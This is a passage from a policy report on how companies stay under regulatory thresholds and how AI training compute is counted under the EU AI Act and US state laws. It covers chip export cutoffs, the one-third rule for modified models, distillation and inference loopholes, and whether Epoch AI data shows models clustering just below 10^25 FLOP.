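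On 17 November 2026, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper chips, the H200's generation, to China in the previous quarter but was no longer shipping them. She did not explain why, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* reports that US policy still allowed Nvidia to sell the H20 and H200 to vetted Chinese companies but barred its newer Blackwell and Rubin chips.

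### Renting chips abroad

Chinese companies could also use restricted chips without importing them, by renting time on them in data centres abroad. A commenter warned BIS about this before the 2023 rule, and the agency replied that it shared the concern and was considering how to respond. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then became some of the largest importers of advanced AI chips, as data centres there served customers in China.

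Whether this was avoidance or evasion is disputed. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS had previously advised that providing computing capacity was not subject to export rules because the provider ships nothing to the user. BIS now says its 2023 rule already prohibited the practice because it restricted exports to third countries "for an entity" headquartered in China. Companies that relied on the earlier advice could reasonably have thought they were complying.

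In November 2026, BIS (2026) announced a rule to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the controls. It took effect on 19 November, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Under this additional cutoff, exporters need a licence if they know that chips are going to a data centre that gives a company headquartered in China, or in certain other countries, access to a combined TPP of more than 12,000,000. That equals about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

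National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the total includes "linked data centers", which share computing resources or workloads, so an operator cannot stay below the cutoff by dividing one customer's work between two connected sites. A customer that rented 700 H100s from each of three unconnected data centres for separate projects might still stay below the cutoff at each. BIS can respond by telling a supplier that particular chips need a licence because of the risk of misuse.

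A cluster at the cutoff is large enough to train a substantial model. A TPP of 12,000,000 corresponds to 7.5 × 10^17 FLOP per second on 16-bit numbers. The cluster would reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP in about 154 days at full speed, or in a little over a year at 40 per cent of full speed.

The table summarises the sequence. The chip figures come from Nvidia's published specifications.

| Rule | Metric | Cutoff | Product below the cutoff | Next rule |
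|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Transfer rate and processing performance, both required | 600 gigabytes per second and 4,800 | A800 (400 and 4,992); H800 (400 and about 15,800) | October 2023: BIS drops the transfer rate |
| October 2023, data-centre chips | TPP and performance density | Lowest combinations: TPP of 2,400 with density of 1.6, or TPP of 1,600 with density of 3.2 | H20 (TPP 2,368, density 2.9) | April 2025: licence requirement for the H20 |
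| October 2023, other chips | TPP | 4,800 | RTX 4090D (about 4,707) | No direct replacement in the rules described here |
| April 2025 | Memory and interconnect bandwidth | The H20's own figures | None; Nvidia sought licences | January 2026: case-by-case review for the H200 and similar chips |
| November 2026 | Combined TPP that a data centre provides to a covered company | 12,000,000 | Too early to tell | None yet |

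### Apple's browsers and app stores

Companies can also dispute the count without changing the product. The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) places duties on large platforms that it calls gatekeepers. It presumes that a company is a gatekeeper for a core service if the company has a turnover of at least €7.5 billion in the EU or a market value of at least €75 billion, and the service has at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU. Since the DMA counts users separately for each service, the result depends on what counts as one service.

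In 2023, Apple told the European Commission that Safari was three web browsers, one each for the iPhone, iPad and Mac, and that only the iPhone version passed the user thresholds. It made a similar argument about the App Store, describing it as five stores for five kinds of device. If the Commission had agreed, the gatekeeper rules would have covered the iPhone versions, but the smaller ones could have escaped them.

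The Commission rejected both arguments in its designation decision of 5 September 2023. It found that Safari served the same purpose on every device, and pointed out that Apple's marketing used the slogan "Same Safari. Different device." In November 2023 Apple went to the EU's General Court to challenge the finding that the App Store is a single service. The DMA also forbids companies to split a service to escape the thresholds, but Apple had not reorganised anything for that purpose and had only described its existing products in a way that produced lower numbers.

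The Commission can also designate a service that falls below the thresholds. The iPad's operating system, iPadOS, had fewer than 45 million monthly users in the EU, but the Commission designated it on 29 April 2024 after an investigation. It found that iPadOS had eleven times the required number of business users, that its number of ordinary users was close to the threshold and likely to grow, and that both groups were locked in to it. In February 2024, the Commission decided not to designate Apple's iMessage, although Apple had reported user numbers above the thresholds.

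### Zalando's missing 53 million users

A similar dispute arose under the Digital Services Act, which places extra duties on online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. These platforms must assess the risks their services create and pay for independent audits, among other duties. In April 2023, the European Commission designated the German online fashion retailer Zalando as one of them, after it had reported more than 83 million users.

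Zalando sells its own goods and also hosts other sellers, and only the hosting part of its site counts as a platform under the Act. Zalando therefore argued that its platform had only about 30 million users, which it estimated from the other sellers' share of its sales. The General Court rejected this argument on 3 September 2025. It held that the Commission could count all 83 million of Zalando's users because Zalando could not tell which of them had seen other sellers' listings.

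In this case, the company's poor records counted against it. In the tax and accounting cases, uncertainty usually let companies choose the reading that suited them. An approach to training compute similar to the one in this case would count every operation in a project except those the developer could show had nothing to do with the final model.

### Applying these cases to model developers

Nvidia's chips are strong evidence that a capable company will redesign its products around a published cutoff, sometimes within weeks. They do not show how common this is, because most of the evidence comes from one company with an unusually large market at stake, and people noticed the chips because they were so close to the limits. The Apple and Zalando cases are known because the companies disputed their designations.

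None of the companies in these cases was training a model. A model developer has less reason to stay below the EU's compute threshold than a chip maker has to stay below an export cutoff, because the developer can still sell its model in the EU after crossing the threshold, while the chip maker can lose its sales to an entire country. But Nvidia could act quickly because it only had to slow down or switch off parts of existing chips, and a developer can reduce its training compute just as simply by ending a run early.

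Chips are also much easier to check. All chips of the same model have the same specifications, the manufacturer advertises them, and a laboratory can buy a chip and measure it. The factories that make chips can also help. BIS's January 2025 rule, *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits*, set out extra checks for chip factories and packaging companies. Under the resulting system, a factory must presume that certain advanced chips are restricted data-centre chips unless it has an accepted reason to treat them otherwise.

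A training run happens once, inside a company, and outsiders cannot read the number of operations off anything it produces. Even for chips, BIS had to rewrite its measure after exporters complained that the industry had no consistent definition of "operations." A regulator that counts training compute also has to define the term.

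## How training compute is counted, and what the count leaves out

To determine whether its model exceeds 10^25 FLOP, a developer has to decide which computations to count. Building a model takes many separate jobs over several months, and only some of them change its parameters. In a close case, whether the threshold applies depends on how the other jobs are counted.

### Where the compute goes

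The first large job is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across trillions of tokens of text. The developer then fine-tunes the model on smaller, carefully chosen datasets so that it follows instructions or does better in a field such as mathematics. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Both generating the attempts and adjusting the parameters take compute.

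Developers also use existing models to write synthetic training data, and may keep only the best of it. Distillation involves two training runs, one for the larger "teacher" model and one for the smaller "student" that learns from it. After release, the model uses compute every time it answers a user, a process called inference. A developer can often get better answers by using more compute on each one, for example by having the model write several and choosing the best.

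### Two ways to estimate the total

The annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) describes two methods. In the hardware-based method, the developer multiplies the number of chips (N), the time they ran in seconds (L), their peak speed (H) and the average share of that speed they reached (U):

C = N × L × H × U

Suppose a developer runs 10,000 H100 chips for 30 days, each with a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second. If the developer estimates that the chips averaged 35 per cent of that speed, the total is about 9.0 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the EU's threshold of 10^25. If the estimate is 40 per cent, the total is about 1.03 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above it.

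The architecture-based method uses the size of the model and its training data. For many large language models, the total is roughly:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here P is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. Training a model with 117 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens therefore takes about 7 × 10^24 FLOP.

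The Commission counts every operation equally, whatever the precision of the numbers, while the American chip rules weight operations by bit length. A developer that switches to 8-bit numbers to get more operations out of the same chips will therefore raise its EU total.

### What the EU and the American states include

The AI Act's preamble says total training compute covers activities meant to improve a model's capabilities before deployment, such as pretraining, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. The European Commission turned this into a general rule that providers should count all compute that contributed, or will contribute, to the model's capabilities. It considers a complete list impossible because training methods change too quickly, so it gives examples of what to include and leave out.

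Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the European Commission will base its enforcement on its guidelines on general-purpose AI. The Commission published them on 18 July 2025, and its website listed no later version in May 2026. Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026) dates guidelines on general-purpose AI to 18 July 2026, exactly a year later, which may be an error.

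California's SB 53 and New York's amended RAISE Act count the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that the developer applies to an earlier foundation model. Neither statute contains anything like the Commission's annex.

| Compute used for | EU, towards 10^25 | California and New York, towards 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Counts | Counts |
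| The developer's own fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Counts | Counts |
| Generating private synthetic data | Counts, including discarded samples | Not mentioned |
| Generating publicly accessible synthetic data | Need not count | Not mentioned |
| Training a teacher model for distillation | Need not count | Not mentioned |
| Training another model whose weights the developer reuses or merges | Counts | Unclear if someone else trained that model |
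| Safety tests and other evaluations | Need not count | Not mentioned |
| Research that only taught the staff something | Need not count | Not mentioned |
| Answering users after release | Does not count | Not mentioned |

The Commission's annex does not name reinforcement learning, but any compute that directly updates the parameters must count. The compute used to generate the model's attempts should also count under the general rule, because the developer could not improve the model without them. The Commission leaves out the compute used to train a reward model, which scores the attempts. It does not address the compute used to run the reward model during training.

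For models not classed as posing systemic risk, including when a provider checks the lower threshold of 10^23, the Commission counts only compute that directly updates the parameters. Compute used to generate synthetic data therefore counts towards the 10^25 threshold but not the 10^23 one.

The two rules on reuse can produce very different totals. If a developer starts from the weights of a model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP, all of that compute counts toward the new model's total. If it instead trains a student model on the same model's outputs, it adds only the compute used to generate those outputs. The student's total may be 5.5 × 10^24 FLOP, even if it has learned most of what the teacher could do.

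The Commission treats everything a provider does to a model after the large pretraining run, including changes after release, as part of the same model's life. It tells providers whose estimate falls below the threshold to keep monitoring the total throughout that life. On this reading, a model released at 9 × 10^24 would become a systemic-risk model if its developer later added 2 × 10^24 of reinforcement learning. But the preamble refers to activities "prior to deployment", which a provider could cite to argue that the later compute doesn't count.

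### A total of 1.1 × 10^25

Suppose a developer uses 7 × 10^24 FLOP for pretraining, 2 × 10^24 for generating private synthetic data and 2 × 10^24 for reinforcement learning. The total is 1.1 × 10^25, so the EU presumes that the model poses a systemic risk. If the developer leaves either the synthetic data or the reinforcement learning out of the count, the total for the same model is 9 × 10^24 and the presumption does not apply.

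Smaller choices also affect the count. Generating a trillion tokens with a trillion-parameter model takes about 2 × 10^24 FLOP, at two operations per parameter per token. The developer might then keep only the best tenth of this text for training.

| What the developer counts | Total (FLOP) | Above 10^25? |
|---|---|---|
| All three items | 1.1 × 10^25 | Yes |
| Everything except the synthetic data | 9.0 × 10^24 | No |
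| Everything except the reinforcement learning | 9.0 × 10^24 | No |
| Only the tenth of the synthetic data that it kept | 9.2 × 10^24 | No |
| Everything except the attempts in reinforcement learning, assuming it trained once on each | 1.05 × 10^25 | Yes |

The Commission rules out the fourth row. In its example, a developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 must count the compute for all 100, because it needed them to find those 10. But the Commission does not count failed synthetic-data experiments whose results the developer discards. If a developer generates ten batches of text and trains on one, the other nine could be failed experiments or the discarded part of a single selection process. Which they are depends on what the developer was trying to do, much as the line between research and administration did for the Chinese firms.

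The exemption for public data is also open to argument. The Commission exempts this data because developers may be unable to tell synthetic text from other public text. That reason doesn't apply to a developer that generated and published the data itself, but the exemption doesn't exclude that case. In the example, publishing the synthetic data might lower the total to 9 × 10^24. Publication would also give other developers and researchers free access to the data, so a developer might have good reasons to publish it anyway.

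The Commission also accepts any estimation method that the provider judges to be accurate to within 30 per cent of the reported figure, partly because providers must make their first estimate before training starts. A developer whose true total is 1.1 × 10^25 could report 8.5 × 10^24 and be within the margin, and one whose true total is 1.3 × 10^25 could report exactly 10^25. But a provider cannot simply pick the lowest figure in the range. It must report its best estimate and document its assumptions and the uncertainty. If the true total is over the threshold, an honest underestimate does not exempt the model.

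### Industry objections to counting synthetic data

While the Commission was drafting the guidelines, *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, an industry position paper in the German parliament's lobby register, called for excluding the compute used to generate synthetic data from the count. It argued that this compute has no direct connection to the data that ends up in training, that developers are unlikely to use a whole synthetic dataset, and that isolating the compute behind the portion they do use is technically infeasible.

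The rule on discarded samples partly answers this objection, because a developer that counts everything it generated doesn't need to isolate the part it kept. The objection is stronger when a developer uses one synthetic dataset for several models. The general rule suggests that all the compute used to generate the data counts towards each model, so if two models share data that took 2 × 10^24 FLOP to generate, the full amount would count towards both. A developer that bought the data from another company may not know how much compute was used to generate it.

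The paper nonetheless supported compute as a temporary measure, because developers would have to track it anyway and the alternatives, such as data or spending, were worse. It recommended that the Commission allow capability tests as an alternative and raise the systemic-risk threshold to 10^26. The guidelines include neither change. The Commission did raise its separate threshold for counting as a general-purpose model, from 10^22 in the draft to 10^23. It explained that several models below 10^23 in its original reference list came from academic groups or research non-profits, which it considered unrepresentative of the models the Act should cover.

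### The one-third rule for modified models

Companies often fine-tune a model that someone else trained, and the Commission does not want each of them to take on a provider's duties. It considers a company the provider of the modified model only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicator is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the original is a systemic-risk model, a company that exceeds that share takes on the systemic-risk duties, including notification. Its documentation, copyright and data-summary duties cover only the modification.

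The Commission chose a relative threshold because training a larger model on the same amount of data takes more compute. It acknowledged that few modifications met the threshold in 2025 and expects more to meet it as companies use more compute to modify models.

A modifier may not know how much compute was used to train the original model because, as the industry paper pointed out, providers would have to disclose that figure only to the authorities. If the modifier cannot know or estimate it, the Commission uses the relevant legal threshold instead. The modifier's cutoff is then a third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, for a systemic-risk model, and a third of 10^23, or about 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP, for other general-purpose models.

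If an ordinary general-purpose model was trained with 8 × 10^24 FLOP, a modifier that knows this figure can use almost 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP before it becomes a provider. A modifier that cannot estimate the figure becomes a provider after about 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP, or 0.4 per cent of the original compute.

The guidelines do not explain how to treat successive modifications. Suppose the original model was trained with 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, so the one-third threshold is 4 × 10^24, and another company modifies it three times, using 3 × 10^24 each time. In total, the company has used 75 per cent as much compute as the original developer. It would become a provider if the threshold applies to the total, but not if it applies to each modification separately.

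| Reading of the rule | First round | Second round | Third round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare each round with the original model | 3 against a mark of 4: below | 3 against 4: below | 3 against 4: below |
| Add the rounds and compare the sum with the original model | 3 against 4: below | 6 against 4: above | 9 against 4: above |
| Compare each round with the model it started from | 3 against 4: below | 3 against 5: below | 3 against 6: below |

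All figures are in units of 10^24 FLOP. The third reading is the most lenient because the threshold rises with each round. Three rounds of 30 per cent, each measured against the latest version, would more than double the original compute without any round passing the threshold.

The Commission's reasoning favours adding the rounds together, at least when one company carries them all out. The guidelines treat everything the original provider does to its model as one continuous process, so it would be odd to count a modifier's rounds separately. The underlying test is whether the model has changed significantly, and a company cannot avoid that test by dividing the work into steps. But the indicator refers to "the modification" in the singular, and a company that improves its model every few months as new data arrives has an ordinary reason to work in rounds.

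Adding up the compute from successive rounds of modification is harder when different companies carry them out. If one company adds 30 per cent to a model's training compute and a second adds another 30 per cent to the result, neither has added enough on its own to become a provider. The second company may not know how much compute the first one used.

There is another gap just below 10^25 FLOP. Suppose one company trains a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP, all for pretraining, and a second company modifies it with another 2 × 10^24, bringing the total to 1.1 × 10^25. If the original provider had done the same work, it would have had to notify the Commission. The second company does not become a provider under the indicator, because its modification used only 22 per cent of the original compute, less than a third. The same gap exists for any original model above 7.5 × 10^24 FLOP, because a modification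 can then take the total past 10^25 before it reaches a third of the original compute.

The draft would have covered this case by allowing the Commission to treat a modified model as a systemic-risk model if the original and added compute together exceeded 10^25. The industry paper objected that a small company could then become a systemic-risk provider by slightly fine-tuning a model already close to the threshold, even if this hardly changed the risk. It also warned that companies might avoid minor safety improvements to stay below the line. The final section on modifiers omits the scenario, but the published text does not show whether this objection was the reason.

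The draft could have imposed heavy duties for a tiny change. The final rule allows two companies to together produce a model above 10^25 FLOP that neither has to report, although the Commission can still designate it.

Some companies modify a model through its owner's online service without holding the weights. The Commission decides case by case who made such a change, and control of the weights may be an important factor. If the Commission attributed the change to the original provider, the compute would count toward that provider's total.

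### Techniques that produce more ability from less counted compute

Two models with the same training compute could differ greatly in ability, even if everyone agreed on how to count it. In *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) examined fine-tuning, model reuse, model expansion and extra inference compute as ways to save training compute. They wrote before the Commission's guidelines appeared and while Executive Order 14110 was still in force.

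Developers fine-tune models to make them follow instructions, distill them to make them cheaper to run, and reuse earlier work to save money. A developer can end up below a threshold without having considered it, so a low compute total alone does not show that the developer was trying to avoid the threshold.

For fine-tuning, Pistillo and Villalobos looked for the smallest amount of extra compute that would detectably improve a model's general ability. They used a scaling law in which a model's error in predicting unseen text falls in proportion to compute raised to the power of −0.15. The error in their data varied by about 1 per cent by chance, so they required an improvement of about 2 per cent:

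0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144

A developer therefore needs about 14.4 per cent more compute. This figure was rounded up to 15 per cent in a recommendation that fine-tuning count towards the American threshold only if it exceeds that share of the original training compute, whether in one round or several combined. In the example of successive modifications, the first round would already count, because 3 × 10^24 is 25 per cent of the original total.

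They rejected counting all fine-tuning because it usually takes less than 1 per cent of the compute used for pretraining, and tens of thousands of modified models already existed. Counting it all would also include work that makes a model safer. The Commission avoided most of the practical problem by counting all of a provider's own fine-tuning but applying the one-third rule to everyone else. A provider near the threshold must still count its safety training. Under the 15 per cent proposal, by contrast, a model at 9 × 10^24 could receive up to 1.35 × 10^24 of uncounted fine-tuning, bringing the true total to about 1.04 × 10^25.

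The 15 per cent figure describes average prediction error, which is a poor guide to specific skills. Pistillo and Villalobos themselves show that fine-tuning with less than 10 per cent of the original compute greatly improved models at narrow tasks such as mathematics, and they cite a method that drastically improved performance on some tasks with 0.1 to 1 per cent. If the danger is one narrow skill, such as finding software vulnerabilities, a model could acquire it with compute well below the proposed mark.

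Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that reusing trained models can cut the compute needed for a given level of performance by a factor of up to about ten. Model reuse includes distillation and two reinforcement learning methods, kickstarting and reincarnation. In kickstarting, a new model learns partly from trained ones and may surpass them. One kickstarted system matched a system trained from scratch in 9.58 times fewer steps. In reincarnation, developers use earlier trained systems to speed up the training of a new one. Reincarnated systems needed 10 to 15 times less compute to match their predecessors, but only 2 to 5 times less to surpass them.

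The estimate for language models is less certain. Some of the evidence compares the sizes of student and teacher models, and a smaller model does not necessarily take proportionally less compute to train. In an experiment that plotted performance against training compute, the best distilled models needed 60 per cent less compute than ordinary ones.

Pistillo and Villalobos proposed that regulators either cover any model whose teacher exceeded the threshold or apply a threshold ten times lower to reused models, which would be 10^24 in the EU. The Commission instead left the teacher's training compute out of the student's total. Harned, in *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, described how a company could train a teacher above 10^25, never market it in the EU and sell only the student there. He doubted that this would work, because the Act also allows other evidence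 of high-impact capabilities. The plan could also fail because, under the guidelines, using a model for internal processes that are essential to a product can count as placing it on the market.

Model expansion means adding new parameters to a trained model and continuing to train the larger version. The larger model improves faster than one trained from scratch because part of it is already trained. In the studies that Pistillo and Villalobos collected, this saved between 20 and 76 per cent of training compute. The 76 per cent came from an image model, and the same study found savings of 39 and 60 per cent for two small language models. Pistillo and Villalobos suggested lowering the EU threshold for expanded models to 5 × 10^24, or 2 × 10^24 to be cautious. Under the Commission's annex, the compute used to train the smaller model counts towards the total, so a developer cannot leave it out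 by expanding in stages. The total is still lower than for an equally capable model trained from scratch.

Developers can also combine whole models. Harned describes a system of six openly available models that improved one another's answers and outscored OpenAI's GPT-4o on one automated test. The Commission adds up compute when a developer merges the weights of several models, but gives no similar rule for separate models that exchange outputs.

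Pistillo and Villalobos caution that all their estimates come from experiments not designed to measure compute savings. They also present the four techniques as examples, not a complete list.

### Compute used to answer questions

The EU count includes compute used to generate synthetic data or reinforcement learning attempts, but not compute used to answer users' questions. A developer can therefore train a smaller model and use more compute for each answer. Pistillo and Villalobos compare this extra compute with the "compute-optimal" level, which is the amount a model normally uses to answer if its developer balanced its size and training data efficiently. They admit this baseline is somewhat artificial, since most developers depart from it.

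They estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the normal level of inference compute can replace about a hundredfold increase in training compute. Gains usually level off after that, except in mathematics and coding, where 100,000 to a million times the normal level can replace a 1,000- to 10,000-fold increase. For a model trained with 10^24 FLOP, they put the normal level at about 10^11 FLOP. If the developer used 10^14 instead, they would treat the model as if it had been trained with 10^26, well above the EU threshold. Their illustration uses 10^15, which they describe as three factors of ten above normal, although it is four. They stress that the exchange rate varies between tasks.

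They also doubt that developers would do this just to avoid a threshold, because every answer would take more compute. Their figures allow a rough check. They describe inference compute as an amount per request, but 10^11 FLOP fits a single token better. By their rule that normal inference compute grows with the square root of training compute, a model trained with 10^26 FLOP would use about 10^12 FLOP per token. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP and run at 1,000 times its normal inference compute would use 10^14 FLOP per token. The smaller model saves about 10^26 FLOP in training but uses about 10^14 FLOP more on every token, so the extra inference compute cancels the saving after about a trillion tokens, or a billion answers of 1,000 tokens each.

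A popular chatbot would exceed that number of queries, so its developer would do better to train the larger model. A company that answers a few thousand difficult research questions a month would stay below it, and could get similar results from the smaller model with far less total compute. Cost is therefore a weak safeguard against a small number of demanding uses.

In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) compared the EU AI Act, the revoked American order and the UK's voluntary code, and found that none attaches a duty to inference compute. The American state laws, which the comparison does not cover, also leave out inference compute because their definitions count only training and later modifications.

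Pistillo and Villalobos propose counting the training equivalent of any inference compute above the normal level toward a model's total. This would be hard to apply to mathematics and coding, because hundreds of models have used more than 10^23 FLOP and regulators would have to watch how each one answers. The amount of inference compute can also change after release, when a developer offers a setting for longer reasoning or a customer requests a hundred answers and picks the best. Ansari points out that inference consists of many small requests, often generated by software, and that monitoring them intrudes on users' privacy, unlike monitoring a training run. A developer can estimate its training total before a run begins but cannot know in advance how much compute customers will use on each question.

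## Compute data on released AI models: is there clustering below the legal lines?

Developers can keep their training compute private. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom also have no independent technical way to check that a reported total is accurate or that a developer has disclosed every relevant run. Outsiders therefore have to estimate training compute. The largest public collection of estimates comes from Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute.

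These estimates show no cluster of models just below 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP. They probably could not show one if it existed, because the typical error is larger than the band in which theory predicts bunching, and because the institute searched for models above 10^25 FLOP, not below it. No economist appears to have published a bunching study of AI training compute.

### The models near 10^25

To find models above 10^25, Epoch AI examined recent releases from companies with enough chips for training runs of that size, top scorers on public benchmarks and the most downloaded large models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. It judged 33 models to be above the line and believes another 22 are below it, but could not confidently rule those out. It rated nine of the 33 estimates as high-precision, 14 as low-precision and ten as speculative. For eight of the speculative estimates,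 including those for OpenAI's o1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, it gave no figure and relied on the model's quality and the developer's resources.

Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* dates the count to June 2025, and the published list still had the same models on 24 November 2026. Every model on it therefore predates 2 August 2025, when the EU's duties began to apply.

The table lists models near the line and the months their developers announced them. The last two totals are calculated from published model and data sizes.

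| Model and developer | Announced | Training compute (10^24 FLOP) | Basis | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, Google | February 2024 | 16 | Benchmark scores | Low |
| Claude 3 Opus, Anthropic | March 2024 | 16 | Benchmark scores | Low |
| GLM-4 (0116), Zhipu | January 2024 | 12 | Parameters and training data | High |
| Pangu Ultra, Huawei | April 2025 | 11 | Parameters and training data | High |
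| Mistral Large, Mistral | February 2024 | 11 | Training cost and price of renting chips | Low |
| Metabrain AI, Aramco | March 2024 | 11 | Parameters and training data | Low |
| Inflection-2, Inflection | November 2023 | 10 | Developer's announcement | High |
| Inflection-2.5, Inflection | March 2024 | 10 | Assumed to match Inflection-2 | Low |
| **The line** | | **10** | | |
| Movie Gen, Meta | October 2024 | Slightly under 10 | Reported figure | Not rated |
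| Yi Lightning, 01.AI | October 2024 | Just under 10 | Not stated | Not rated |
| Qwen-2.5 72B, Alibaba | September 2024 | 7.9 | Treated as known | Not rated |
| Llama-3 70B, Meta | April 2024 | 6.3 | Treated as known | Not rated |
| Qwen3 235B, Alibaba | May 2025 | 4.8 | Parameters and training data | Not rated |
| Kimi K2, Moonshot | July 2025 | 3.0 | Parameters and training data | Not rated |

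In the earlier worked example, developers that wanted between 1 and 1.63 times the line stopped just short of it. Eight models in the table fall in that band, and four fall in the band below the line that is equally wide on a logarithmic scale. Bunching would produce the opposite pattern. But the count below the line is incomplete, because the institute named those models only as reference points or to test its methods, and some of the 22 uncertain models may belong there.

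Whether Inflection-2.5 falls above or below a legal line depends on an assumption about its training compute. Inflection said it had used 40 per cent of the compute of GPT-4, which Epoch AI estimates at 2.1 × 10^25, so the total would be 8.4 × 10^24. Epoch instead assumed that Inflection had used at least as much as for Inflection-2, because the newer model scored better. That is a reasonable guess, but better methods can also raise scores without more compute.

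Inflection's statement and Meta's figure for Movie Gen are the closest thing to developers' own reports that their models were below 10^25. Inflection was making a claim about efficiency, 17 months before the duties applied. Neither is evidence that a developer stopped below that level because of the law.

### Models released since the duties began

Models from before August 2025 could serve as a comparison group, as the years before the 2008 reform did in the Chinese research study, but equally good figures for later models are scarce. In September 2026, the largest training run known to Epoch AI was still xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. That is 50 times the European line and five times the American one, so it provides no evidence of behaviour just below either.

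It is unclear whether the training compute of Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, announced in September 2025, exceeds 10^25, because its number of active parameters is unknown. Like many recent models, it uses a mixture-of-experts design, in which only some of the parameters are active for each token, so the formula for its training compute is 6 × active parameters × tokens. Qwen3-Max has about a trillion parameters in total, and Alibaba trained it on 36 trillion tokens, so its training compute exceeds 10^25 if more than about 46 billion parameters are active.

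Published figures for similar models don't settle whether Qwen3-Max was trained with more or less than 10^25 FLOP. According to the web page *synthetic pretraining tracker*, Kimi K2 has 32 billion active parameters out of a trillion, and Qwen3 235B has 22 billion out of 235 billion. If Qwen3-Max has the same share of active parameters as Kimi K2, its training compute is about 6.9 × 10^24 FLOP. If it has the same share as Qwen3 235B, the figure is about 2.0 × 10^25 FLOP.

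Even with good recent data, the earlier models would be an imperfect comparison group. Legislators adopted the Act in 2024, so developers could have planned around the threshold before its duties applied. The kind of model near the line also changes quickly. Training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI. In early 2024, a model at 10^25 could be a company's flagship, but today it is more likely to be a cheaper, mid-sized product or the work of a smaller company. A change in the number of models near the line could reflect this shift rather than the duties.

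The list has even less data around 10^26 FLOP. Only two models have estimates above that line, Grok-3 at 4.6 × 10^26 and Claude Opus 4 at 1.5 × 10^26. Epoch AI thinks Anthropic probably trained Opus 4 with between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26 FLOP, a range that includes the line. The highest estimate below the line is GPT-4.5's, at 6.4 × 10^25. In the worked example, only developers who wanted to use up to 1.19 times the line would cut back to stay below it, and no model on the list has an estimate that close. The list also ends before California's law took effect in January 2026.

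### How estimation error hides a pile

Epoch AI estimates the compute of many closed models from their benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it fits a curve relating compute to score using models whose compute is known, then reads off the compute that matches the closed model's score. The final estimate is the median across benchmarks. To check the method, Epoch left out models with known compute and estimated their compute from the others. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90 per cent interval from 1.1 to 5.0.

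Some of the largest errors in the check involved models just below 10^25. The method put Qwen-2.5 72B at 1.5 × 10^25, almost twice its true figure of 7.9 × 10^24, and Llama-3 70B at 2.0 × 10^25, more than three times its true figure. If their developers had kept their compute secret, both models would have appeared above the line. This is a serious problem for detecting avoidance. Because the method infers compute from ability, it tends to overestimate the compute of models that developers keep under the line by training efficiently or distilling a larger model.

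To estimate roughly how much an error of this size would hide, suppose again that developers plan 20 models a year in each tenfold range of compute, so that about four fall between 1 and 1.63 times the line. Assume also that errors are as likely to be too high as too low, follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, and average a factor of 2.2.

| Average error of the estimates | Share of the four models estimated below the line if nobody avoids it | Share if all four stop at the line | Extra models that appear below the line each year |
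|---|---|---|---|
| Factor of 2.2 | 40% | 50% | 0.4 |
| 10 per cent | 10% | 50% | 1.6 |

Even if all four developers stopped at the line, the estimates would show less than half an extra model below it each year. A yearly count that averages four typically varies by about two through chance alone. With an average error of only 10 per cent, the effect would be four times as large but still smaller than that variation. The assumption of 20 models a year is also generous. At most 31 of the listed models fall between 10^25 and 10^26, and developers announced them over the 27 months from March 2023 to June 2025, or fewer than 14 a year.

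Estimates from hardware are more direct but still too imprecise. Even if a company reveals how many chips it used and for how long, a researcher has to guess what share of their peak speed the chips reached. Large training runs typically reach 30 to 50 per cent, according to *Estimation*, Epoch AI's guide to its methods. The total at 50 per cent is 1.67 times the total at 30 per cent, a wider gap than the whole predicted band. Even records rated "Confident", the best rating in Epoch AI's database, have a 90 per cent interval of three times higher or lower. For an estimate of 10^25, that interval runs from about 3.3 × 10^24 to 3 × 10^25.

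Estimating training compute from a model's size and the amount of training data works better, but developers usually publish both numbers only for models whose weights they release. The result still differs from the legal total because Epoch AI records fine-tuning separately from the main training figure, while the European Commission includes it. A model listed at 9 × 10^24 operations could therefore be above 10^25 under the Commission's rules, and a cluster just below 10^25 in the public data might include models that are over the legal threshold.

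The database also groups models differently than a regulator would. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) counts DeepSeek's V3 and R1, a reasoning model made by training V3 further, as one model. This avoids listing a huge number of variants, but if a developer kept a modified version below a threshold, that version would not appear separately.

### Forecasts of the number of models

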